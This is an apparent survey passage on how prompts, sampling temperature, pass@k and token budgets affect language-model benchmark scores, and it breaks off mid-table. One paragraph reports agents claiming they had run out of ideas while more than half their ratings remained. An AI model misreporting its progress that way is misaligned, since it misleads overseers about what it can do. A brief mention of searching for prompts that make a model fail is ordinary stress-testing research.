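In Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' tests with Llama 3 8B, good examples usually raised scores more than good instructions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the starting prompt scored 36.1%. Optimised instructions alone raised this to 36.8%, random search over examples to 45.8%, and MIPRO to 46.4%. Examples helped less than instructions when the task had a long list of conditional rules, which a few examples can't easily convey. When the required answer format depended on whether the answer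 was a person, a date or something else, random search over examples reached only 10.4%, compared with 14.6% for optimising instructions alone and 23.3% for optimising both.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what people do by hand. It splits the tuning items into one group for finding failures and another for comparing prompts. In each round, the optimiser runs a prompt on a small batch from the first group. A language model then reads the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same batch, the optimiser scores it on the whole second group and adds it to a pool of candidates.

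An optimiser that always revises the best candidate prompt tends to get stuck, because it uses its whole budget on small variations of one idea. GEPA therefore picks among the prompts that do best on at least one item, and favours those that do best on many. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this raised scores by an average of 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best candidate.

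Over six tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0% to 65.2%, while MIPROv2 reached 58.7%. More than two-fifths of GEPA's total gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose from 38% to 69%. There, the model was part of a program that searches for documents in several steps, and the starting prompt for the second search told it only to produce a query from a question and a summary. GEPA replaced this with a page of advice on how to find the missing document. The size of the gain therefore reflects how bare the starting prompt was as much as how good the optimiser is.

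### Most of the gain came from chain of thought

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested what these methods add to an established leaderboard in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*. HELM, a benchmarking framework from Stanford, typically gives every model the same fixed prompt. They compared this prompt with four alternatives on six models and seven benchmarks, which covered general reasoning (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and GSM8K) and medicine (MedCalc-Bench, Medec, HeadQA and MedBullets).

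They built the alternatives with DSPy, a programming framework that treats the parts of a prompt as adjustable. The simplest one put HELM's instruction into DSPy's layout, and the next also asked for a chain of thought. The other two added random search or MIPROv2 to the chain-of-thought prompt. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | HELM prompt | DSPy layout | Chain of thought | Random search | MIPROv2 |
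|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

Models scored 6 points higher on average with their best prompt than with HELM's prompt. Nearly all of this gain came from chain of thought, which raised the mean score from 61.4% to 66.2%. The two optimisers together averaged 66.3%, but they added over 1,700 tokens to HELM's prompt, compared with 164 for chain of thought.

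To isolate the effect of chain of thought, Aali and colleagues ran prompts with and without it on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, keeping the instructions and examples the same. Qwen3 4B averaged 21.7% with it and 8.7% without, while GPT-4o averaged 26.8% with it and 19.9% without. Scores also varied less between prompts when the models wrote out their reasoning.

Optimisers did improve scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% with the plain layout, 75.3% with chain of thought and 78.8% with MIPROv2. But MIPROv2 lowered Llama 3.3's score on MMLU-Pro from 64.7% to 56.5%, possibly because it had only 35 training and 35 validation items there. DSPy's developers intend MIPROv2 for use with at least 200.

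Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's prompt, but Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% when each model had its best prompt. This reversal is weak evidence, since the 95% intervals overlap both times. The reversal on GSM8K is clearer, since GPT-4o went from three points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to more than six ahead, and the final intervals don't overlap. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude by 13 points with HELM's prompt, but that lead disappeared when each model had its best prompt.

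Aali and colleagues ran each search and each evaluation only once, at a temperature of zero, so their intervals reflect uncertainty about the questions but not the chance that a second search would have found a different prompt. They also picked each model's best prompt by its evaluation score, which slightly inflates the 6-point gain. The models are old, with the newest from August 2025, and only o3 Mini is a reasoning model.

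### What a model does without being asked

The measured benefit of chain-of-thought prompting depends on how the model responds without it. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out that developers now train models on many worked solutions, so the models often write out their steps without being asked.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this matters. They tested 29 open models, six larger models and Qwen4-Max (a commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode switched off) on mathematics and reasoning questions. Each model answered with a chain of thought and in two direct conditions. In the requested baseline, the prompt asked for the final answer only. In the forced baseline, the evaluator wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and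 allowed at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

When asked for the answer only, the open models still ran past 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K questions, and many of these long replies contained reasoning. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", about a third of the replies were long. If long replies score like chain-of-thought answers and short ones like forced answers, then

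gain over requested baseline ≈ (1 − *w*) × gain over forced baseline

where *w* is the share of long replies. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen4-Max gained 16.0 points from chain of thought over its forced answers. With a *w* of 0.79, the formula predicts a gain of about 3.4 points over its requested answers, and the measured gain was 2.7. So reasoning was worth a great deal to the model, but asking for it was worth little. An evaluator who forgot to ask would have understated its score by only a few points.

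The same study shows how few-shot examples can accidentally hide ability. On GSM8K, five examples that gave only the answers led the models to stop showing their work. The share of long replies fell from 44% to 4%, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points on average. The same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the forced condition, where the models couldn't reason anyway.

In about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline changed which model gained more from chain of thought. Both baselines have flaws, since writing the start of a model's reply can itself disturb the model, and the formula failed on HotpotQA, where long replies were often just long names. The choice matters less for the newest flagship models, because three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

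### Whether the search still pays for reasoning models

The average for o3 Mini was slightly higher with the plain DSPy layout than with any of the chain-of-thought prompts, which suggests that asking a reasoning model to reason is mostly redundant. Meincke and colleagues' 2025 Wharton report on chain of thought similarly found that it gave reasoning models marginal gains at best and slowed their replies.

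The prompt still mattered for o3 Mini. Moving HELM's instruction into DSPy's layout raised its score by nine points on GPQA and five on GSM8K, and these two benchmarks account for most of its average gain. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that made GPT-5 Mini fail. Adding irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins to the instructions lowered its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of the answer. Nobody would write that prompt by accident, but it shows that a model can reason well and still lose nearly all its marks because it misreads the answer format.

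Tests on models from 2026 give mixed results. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on two open reasoning models, starting from a one-line prompt. On MATH-500, it raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 85.2% to 90.8%. DeepSeek improved mainly by putting its answers into a form that the marking program accepted, while for Qwen more of the completed answers were actually correct. On HotpotQA, GEPA helped neither model, and for Qwen it found nothing better than the one-line prompt. In a pilot that started from a carefully written prompt, neither GEPA nor a second optimiser found any improvement.

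*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisers on eight models. Performance improved, stayed the same or fell, depending on the combination of optimiser and model. With the starting prompt, Muse Spark 1.2 gave illegal moves 9% of the time, even though every prompt listed the legal ones. Here too, bad formatting may be partly responsible, according to the researchers.

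There is less evidence on the larger commercial models. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 with OPRO, an older optimiser that shows a model previous prompts and their scores and asks for a better one. GPT-5.5 rose from 52% to 57% on one set of cases and from 61% to 67% on another, and Opus 4.7 rose from 37% to 45% on the second. None of these changes was statistically significant. But the sets had only 40 and 49 cases, so a five-point gain is about two cases, and a test this small would miss most gains an evaluator might care about.

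A search may also fail simply because the optimiser is weak. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini revise its own prompts for three rounds, and its average over six benchmarks stayed at about 74%. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes a newer optimiser in which an agent edits the prompt. On a test of protecting private information, the agent normally received separate feedback on the quality of each answer and on leaks. When the agent received only the total score, the optimiser reached 84.2% with GPT-4.1 Mini as the agent, 85.3% with GPT-5 and 93.3% with Claude Opus 4.6. The better agent apparently worked out from the individual outputs what needed changing. So even if newer models need less prompting, they are also better at finding prompts.

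It is less clear what a good prompt for a strong model looks like. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that longer prompts that explain how to do a task tend to bring out better reasoning. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), edits that made prompts more complex were associated with lower scores on mathematics and on questions that combine several facts. It also notes that a prompt optimised for one benchmark often loses its advantage on another, whichever model is used. *Beyond the Answer* warns that the results of prompt optimisation depend strongly on the model, which complicates any comparison that uses a single tuned prompt. However, prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

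Agents may gain more from better prompts than models that answer single questions, because an agent also decides how long to keep working. In a case study from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model write poems that a judge would like. The agent had to learn the judge's taste from a limited number of ratings. Better prompts and scaffolds for the agent together roughly doubled its score at every rating limit tested.

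The most effective addition to the prompt was a statement that the judge's taste was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible. This addition alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.13 to 0.41 on the study's normalised scale. The best scaffolds frequently cleared the agent's context, for instance by handing the work to a fresh copy with a summary whenever the agent tried to submit. Telling the agent to work harder helped much less. In 13 of 15 such runs, the agent claimed that it had run out of ideas or could not improve further, and on average it still had more than half its ratings left.

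These agents evidently gave up long before they reached the limit of their ability, but the doubling overstates how much a better prompt alone can do. Some of the scaffolds used over twice as many tokens. The statement that near-perfect scores are possible is also a hint about the task, as well as encouragement. The researchers could include it because they had designed the task, but an evaluator with an unsolved research problem wouldn't know whether it was true.

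## Temperature and other sampling settings

An evaluator who has settled on a prompt still has to choose how the program draws each token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gives the standard formula with temperature:

*P*(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

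where *z*ᵢ is the token's score, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are:

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs pick the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

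The effect of temperature depends on the gaps between the tokens' scores. If the second-ranked token scores *d* points below the top token, it is exp(−*d*/*T*) times as likely to be chosen. With a gap of 1, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases this ratio from 0.37 to 0.61. With a gap of 10, the ratio rises from 0.00005 to 0.007, so the top token is still chosen more than 99% of the time. A model whose top token has a large lead at nearly every step will therefore behave much the same over a wide range of temperatures.

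### Cutting off unlikely tokens

A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and most of them would make no sense as the next one. Each is very unlikely, but together they can still cause trouble. If the senseless tokens have a combined probability of 0.1% at each step, a reply of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Evaluators and providers therefore often remove the unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. There are three common rules:

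- Top-k keeps the *k* most likely tokens. As Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, the program then divides each remaining probability by their sum. In the example above, with *k* = 2 and a temperature of 1, the two remaining tokens end up with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds *p*.
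- Min-p keeps every token that is at least a chosen fraction as likely as the top token.

Top-p and min-p interact with temperature, but top-k does not, because temperature never changes the order of the tokens. This is how many of the three tokens each rule keeps when the program applies the temperature first:

| Temperature | Top-k, *k* = 2 | Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | Min-p, fraction 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
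| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Top-p and min-p let through the most tokens when the distribution is flattest, which is also when unlikely tokens do the most harm. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025) compared several cut-off rules in *p-less Sampling*, using three older models at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. With the existing rules, accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions often fell at high temperatures. It fell much less with their own rule, which sets the cut-off from the whole distribution. A published temperature of 1.5 is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also gives the cut-off.

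### Pass@k and the best temperature

The best temperature for one attempt may be a poor choice for many. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *q* on each attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

The evaluator doesn't know *q*, only that *c* out of *n* attempts were correct. Putting *c*/*n* in place of *q* gives an estimate that is too low on average whenever *k* is more than 1. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI popularised an unbiased estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

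pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. The simple substitution would give 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44, because it allows the same failed attempt to count twice. The evaluator needs at least *k* attempts to use the estimator, and many more for a precise result. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

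Now take two questions. At a low temperature, the model always gets the first right and always gets the second wrong. At a higher one, it sometimes slips on the first but occasionally solves the second:

| Temperature | Success rate, question 1 | Success rate, question 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Higher | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

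Extra attempts at the low temperature don't help, because the model repeats the same wrong answer to the second question. At the higher temperature, they make up for slips on the first question and give the model ten chances at the second. The low temperature is better for measuring how the model does in one attempt, and the higher one for finding out whether it can ever solve these problems.

### What happens on real benchmarks

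Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured this trade-off in unusual detail. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B and gpt-oss 20B on LiveCodeBench (programming), MATH-500 and Hi-ToM (questions about what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs). They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. These are some of the results for Mistral 7B on LiveCodeBench, in per cent:

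| Temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.8 | 26.6 | 37.3 |
| 0.3 | 18.6 | 38.0 | 66.0 |
| 0.8 | 16.4 | 47.5 | 87.9 |
| 1.0 | 14.3 | 46.6 | 89.1 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | 27.3 | 65.9 |

A temperature of 0.3 scores four points higher than 1.0 with one attempt, but 23 points lower with 512 attempts. The percentages are higher than ordinary benchmark scores because Orly and colleagues left out questions that the model almost never solved at any temperature. For Mistral, this removed more than 600 of the 975 programming questions.

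Not every model had such a clear trade-off. On the same benchmark, gpt-oss 20B scored highest at a temperature of 0.8 or 0.9 whether it had 1, 16, 256 or 1,024 attempts. It scored 40.8% at 0.9 and 34.4% at 0.1 with one attempt, so an evaluator who chose 0.1 to be safe would have recorded a score about six points lower. With one attempt, Qwen3-8B scored within about a point of 58% at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.0, but with 16 attempts it scored highest at about 1.2.

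For individual questions, the success rate usually had a single peak as the temperature changed. It was either highest at temperature 0 and fell from there, or it started at zero, rose to a maximum and fell again. This makes sense at the extremes, because a perfectly repeatable model always succeeds or always fails at temperature 0, and any model produces nonsense at very high temperatures. The evidence for what happens in between is weaker than it looks, because Orly and colleagues fitted curves to their data with a method that allowed only one peak, though they report no sign of a second peak in the measurements themselves.

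### Mixing temperatures

Spreading the attempts over several temperatures might help if each question has its own best temperature. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mix for each number of attempts, *k*. For Mistral on LiveCodeBench, for at least some values of *k*, the best mix had a pass rate about 10% higher, in relative terms, than any single temperature held fixed across all *k*. But most of this advantage disappeared when they chose the best single temperature for each *k*, which scored within about 0.1 percentage points of the best mix.

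They give two reasons. The first is that splitting attempts between temperatures leaves fewer attempts at each one. Suppose two equally hard questions have different best temperatures, at which each has a small success rate *q*ₑ, and both have a success rate *q*꜀ at a compromise temperature. If neither question is ever solved at the other's best temperature, splitting *k* attempts evenly between the two gives each question about *kq*ₑ/2 successes. Using the compromise temperature for all *k* attempts gives each about *kq*꜀. Splitting therefore helps only if *q*ₑ is more than twice *q*꜀, which is rarely true for questions of similar difficulty.

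The second is that only some questions matter for a given *k*. Orly and colleagues define the hardness *H* of a question as the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of solving it. The gain from one more attempt after *k* is then roughly

(1/*H*) exp(−*k*/*H*)

which is largest when *H* = *k*. The model will solve much easier questions anyway, and it will miss much harder ones whatever the temperature. With ten attempts, most of the difference between settings comes from questions that the model solves between about 2% and 27% of the time. The best temperature can vary with hardness, but the evaluator only needs the one that suits this band.

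This also means the temperature doesn't have to be chosen very precisely. When Orly and colleagues chose temperatures on artificially skewed mixtures of easy and hard questions, most of the choices lowered the pass rate on the original mixture by less than 10%. This suggests that an evaluator who picks the temperature on a separate tuning set will often lose little, even if that set's mix of difficulty differs from the test's.

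The Hi-ToM results show a risk of using pass@k for multiple-choice questions. Each question has 15 options, and the study kept only questions that the model answered correctly less than 30% of the time at its best temperature. Qwen3-8B did best at temperatures of 2.5 to 3.0, which would ruin most replies. A random guess is right one time in 15, but 16 random guesses include the right answer 67% of the time. The high temperatures probably helped because random answers score better under pass@k than the same mistake repeated, and the results are weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

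All four models are small. On MATH-500 and Hi-ToM, Orly and colleagues switched off Qwen3's thinking mode and made gpt-oss start its reply with the final answer section, so these results don't cover models that reason at length.

### Stronger models and the cost of temperature 0

The best recent evidence for larger reasoning models comes from *3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a model writes a script that builds one of 212 objects in the 3D modelling program Blender. *3DCodeBench* tested three Gemini 3 models at temperatures of 0, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, three times each, at a high level of reasoning.

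When Gemini 3.1 Pro had a text description of the object, its scripts worked 69.2% of the time at a temperature of 0, 68.4% at 0.7 and 69.3% at 1.0. Gemini 3 Flash was similarly stable over this range. Every model did worst at 2.0, where Pro's success rate fell by about 10 percentage points with text descriptions and 18 with pictures. The smallest model, Flash Lite, was more sensitive to temperature. It did best at 0.7, and its success rate with pictures was about 17 points lower at 2.0.

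With text descriptions, Flash Lite used about 63,000 reasoning tokens per object at temperature 0, compared with about 4,000 at 0.7, so one pass through the benchmark cost $20.34 instead of $2.47. Gao and colleagues note that Google warns against temperatures below 1. A likely cause is repetition, a common problem with greedy decoding. If the most likely continuation leads back to an earlier point in the reasoning, there is no randomness to break the loop. Pro, by contrast, used fewer reasoning tokens at 0 than at 1. A model that uses many more at 0 could exhaust a tight token budget.

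Grover also found flat results at low temperatures, though in a much smaller study. Qwen2.5-3B and Mixtral-8x7B, both instruction-tuned, answered 240 arithmetic questions about equally well with greedy decoding and at temperatures up to 1. The accuracy of OLMoE-7B, which was not instruction-tuned, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Grover concludes that instruction tuning protects a model against sampling noise. That would make sense if tuning increases the top token's lead in score, since sampling would then pick other tokens less often. But the drop amounts to about five questions, and Grover tested only one model without instruction tuning.

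### Recommended values and ignored settings

Many evaluators don't search for a temperature at all and use the values that the developer recommends. Yang, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this in *AIDABench*, a benchmark of data analysis tasks, to avoid tuning the settings for each task. They list these values, among others:

| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | Not set | Not set |
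| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 0.95 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Max, not thinking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.0 | Default | Default |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

The developer's recommended sampling settings are a sensible default. The developer has probably tested the model most thoroughly at these values, and many users will run it that way. Recommended values also differ enough between models that one shared temperature would suit some better than others. However, settings recommended for everyday use, where people see one reply, may not be the best choice for pass@k.

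DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode accepts the sampling settings but ignores them, and some other reasoning modes don't support them. Developers have several plausible reasons for this. They train reasoning models on replies that the models sample themselves, so a model learns to reason well under the settings used in training. A much lower temperature can make it repeat itself, while a much higher one adds random errors to a chain of thousands of tokens, where one early mistake can make the later steps wrong. Few users would benefit from changing the temperature, and many could make the model's output much worse.

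DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode ignores the temperature setting, which can mislead an evaluator. If someone ran it at five temperatures, the scores would differ only by chance, and the model would look robust to temperature changes. Before trusting a flat result, the evaluator should check the provider's documentation to see whether the setting has any effect, or confirm that an extreme value changes the output.

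### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

Even with greedy decoding, replies to the same prompt can differ between runs. Yang and colleagues provide indirect evidence of this in *AIDABench*, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's score at temperature 0 rose from 59.4 with one run to 70.8 with the best of three. Identical runs would have produced no gain. Gemini 3 Pro gained about as much at temperature 1. Part of Claude's gain may come from the grading, since language models judged the results and might have graded the same answer differently each time.

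Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. Language models usually run at much lower precision. Adding numbers in a different order slightly changes the scores of all tokens, which rarely matters unless two tokens are almost tied for the highest score. In that case, the other token may be chosen, and the rest of the reply can differ.

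In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced the changing order of additions between runs to batching. A provider processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up its additions. The reply to a prompt can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

Horace He and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B to tell them about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the model's operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. The change also slowed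 generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

An evaluator who runs an open model can make the same trade, but one who uses a commercial interface usually can't. Switching providers can mean different hardware and software and more heavily rounded weights, as well as the truncated replies and lower length limits that Epoch AI found on GPQA-Diamond. Fixing the random seed, which determines the sequence of random draws, doesn't solve the problem. In the 3DCodeBench runs at temperature 0, the final scripts were nearly identical across seeds, but the reasoning before them differed. Anthropic's interface doesn't accept a seed when the amount of reasoning is left to the model.

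A score can be imprecise even if it is perfectly repeatable. If a model has two nearly tied ways to start a solution and only one of them works, greedy decoding always picks the same one. The item then counts as right or wrong, although a tiny change in the prompt might have reversed the result. Several runs at a moderate temperature would show that the model succeeds about half the time.

### Separating a setting's effect from noise

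Run-to-run variation can be larger than the effects evaluators look for. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models on mathematics benchmarks with 20 random seeds each. They found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds, with the most variation on small tests such as AIME 2024, which has 30 questions. Scores also changed with the sampling settings, prompt format, hardware and software.

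For a test with *m* questions, where the model answers question *i* correctly with probability *q*ᵢ, the standard deviation of a single run's score is

*s* = √(Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)) / *m*

if the model's successes on different questions are independent. It is largest when every *q*ᵢ is 0.5, which gives 9.1 points for 30 questions and 3.6 for the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. The upper part of the range that Hochlehnert and colleagues reported is thus more than independent draws can produce on a 30-question test. Either something made many questions fail together in some runs, or those figures describe a wider kind of spread. Five points is entirely plausible, though, and already equals one and a half questions on AIME.

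Suppose an evaluator compares two temperatures on such a test and finds a difference of six points. If each run has a standard deviation *s* and there are *r* runs at each temperature, the standard error of the difference is

*s* × √(2/*r*)

With *s* = 5 and one run at each temperature, the standard error of the difference is 7.1 points, so the six-point difference could easily be chance. With ten runs each, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the difference is much more likely to be real. To detect a two-point difference at two standard errors, the evaluator would need 50 runs at each temperature.

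The same calculation helps interpret other people's results. In the 3DCodeBench sweep, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded about 69% of the time on 212 objects, so the standard deviation of one run could be as high as 3.2 points. With three runs per temperature, the standard error of a difference between two temperatures could be up to 2.6 points. The sweep shows that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 doesn't have an enormous effect on this model's success rate, but it could have missed a difference of five points.

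More runs don't reduce the other source of uncertainty, the choice of questions. Another 30 competition problems might favour a different temperature. Orly and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new set of questions from the original one, with some questions repeated and others left out, and recalculating the scores. They used the same redrawn set for every temperature, so an unusually hard set lowered all the scores together and most of its effect cancelled out in the comparison. Without this pairing, the uncertainty in each score was large enough to hide real differences between temperatures.

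Careful retesting can also shrink seemingly secure results. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published reasoning models under one standard setup, most of those trained with reinforcement learning improved only modestly on their starting points, far less than their developers had claimed.

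## Reasoning effort and token budgets

Besides choosing the sampling settings, an evaluator has to decide how many tokens a model may use. Three settings commonly control this.

Reasoning effort is set in named levels, such as low, medium or high, rather than fixed amounts, so a model at high effort may still answer an easy question quickly. A reasoning-token limit caps the reasoning in a single call to the model. An agent calls the model for every step, sometimes hundreds of times, so evaluators usually set a token budget for the whole task as well. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used all three in its main experiment: high effort, a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, and a budget of between 5 and 30 million tokens per task.

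Budgets of this size are smaller than they sound because they include input tokens, and an agent rereads its context at every step. An agent that takes 150 steps with an average context of 60,000 tokens uses 9 million input tokens, even if it writes only 100,000. Some evaluators limit turns, hours or dollars instead, with much the same effect.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shows how much effort can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games, and one set of results was:

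| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

The model scored 45 points higher at maximum reasoning effort than at low effort and cost about a third less to run, perhaps because a model that plans each move better needs fewer moves. But it scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort, so more reasoning doesn't always improve the score. In ARC Prize's other set of results for the same model, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level.

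*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information into hierarchies, reports no benefit from higher reasoning effort. High effort changed GPT-5.6 Terra's mean score by −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +0.7. It increased token use by only 12%, so this result is only weak evidence of what much longer reasoning would do.

### Why a capped run gives only a lower bound

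If a model uses up its budget before it finishes, the evaluator can't tell whether it would have succeeded with a larger one. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) has an extreme example. With a cap of 115,000 output tokens, an agent passed 1 of 48 runs in which it had to construct a simulation. It had typically used up its budget before writing anything. With a cap of 230,000, it passed 32 of 62. An evaluator who tried only the smaller cap might have concluded that the model couldn't do the work.

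Now suppose that an agent gets five attempts at a task, with 10 million tokens for each. Three attempts succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens. One gives up after 3 million, and one is still working at 10 million. The score at any budget *t* up to 10 million is

score(*t*) = attempts that succeeded within *t* tokens / all attempts

which is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. With a larger budget, these attempts would have scored at least 60% and at most 80%, because only the unfinished one could still have changed the result. Averaging over many tasks gives a capability curve, which shows the score at each budget. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the model would probably score higher with more tokens. But not every unfinished attempt hides a success, since some agents would go on failing however long they had.

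Tight limits also distort scores on single questions. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) used replies that six models wrote with a limit of 256,000 tokens to calculate how accurate the models would have been with lower limits. The loss of accuracy depended more on how many tokens a model normally used than on how accurate it was. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 4,800 tokens per reply and Qwen 3.6 Plus about 18,100, so a strict limit would mostly penalise Qwen for writing at length. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) compared four models at seven token budgets on three benchmarks, and on each benchmark the best model changed with the budget.

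### AISI's test of larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI wanted to know how much ability evaluations miss at ordinary token budgets. They ran six models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) on five benchmarks. They also used AISI's existing results on two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. The models date from April 2025 to April 2026.

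The main experiment used one simple scaffold for everything, with three features that help a model make use of more tokens:

- Budgets were 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults, by the researchers' own description.
- Context compaction let a run continue for longer than the model's context would normally allow. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced earlier steps with a summary.
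- A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. A second model ended the run if it judged three or more consecutive answers to be equivalent.

Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. In five attempts, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it learned whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, it learned how many points it had earned. In both conditions, the model then received a prompt inviting it to refine its answer or try something different.

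The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual budget and the larger one. Where published budgets cover a range, the gain is measured from the top of the range. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, to make the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
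|---|---|---|---|---|---|
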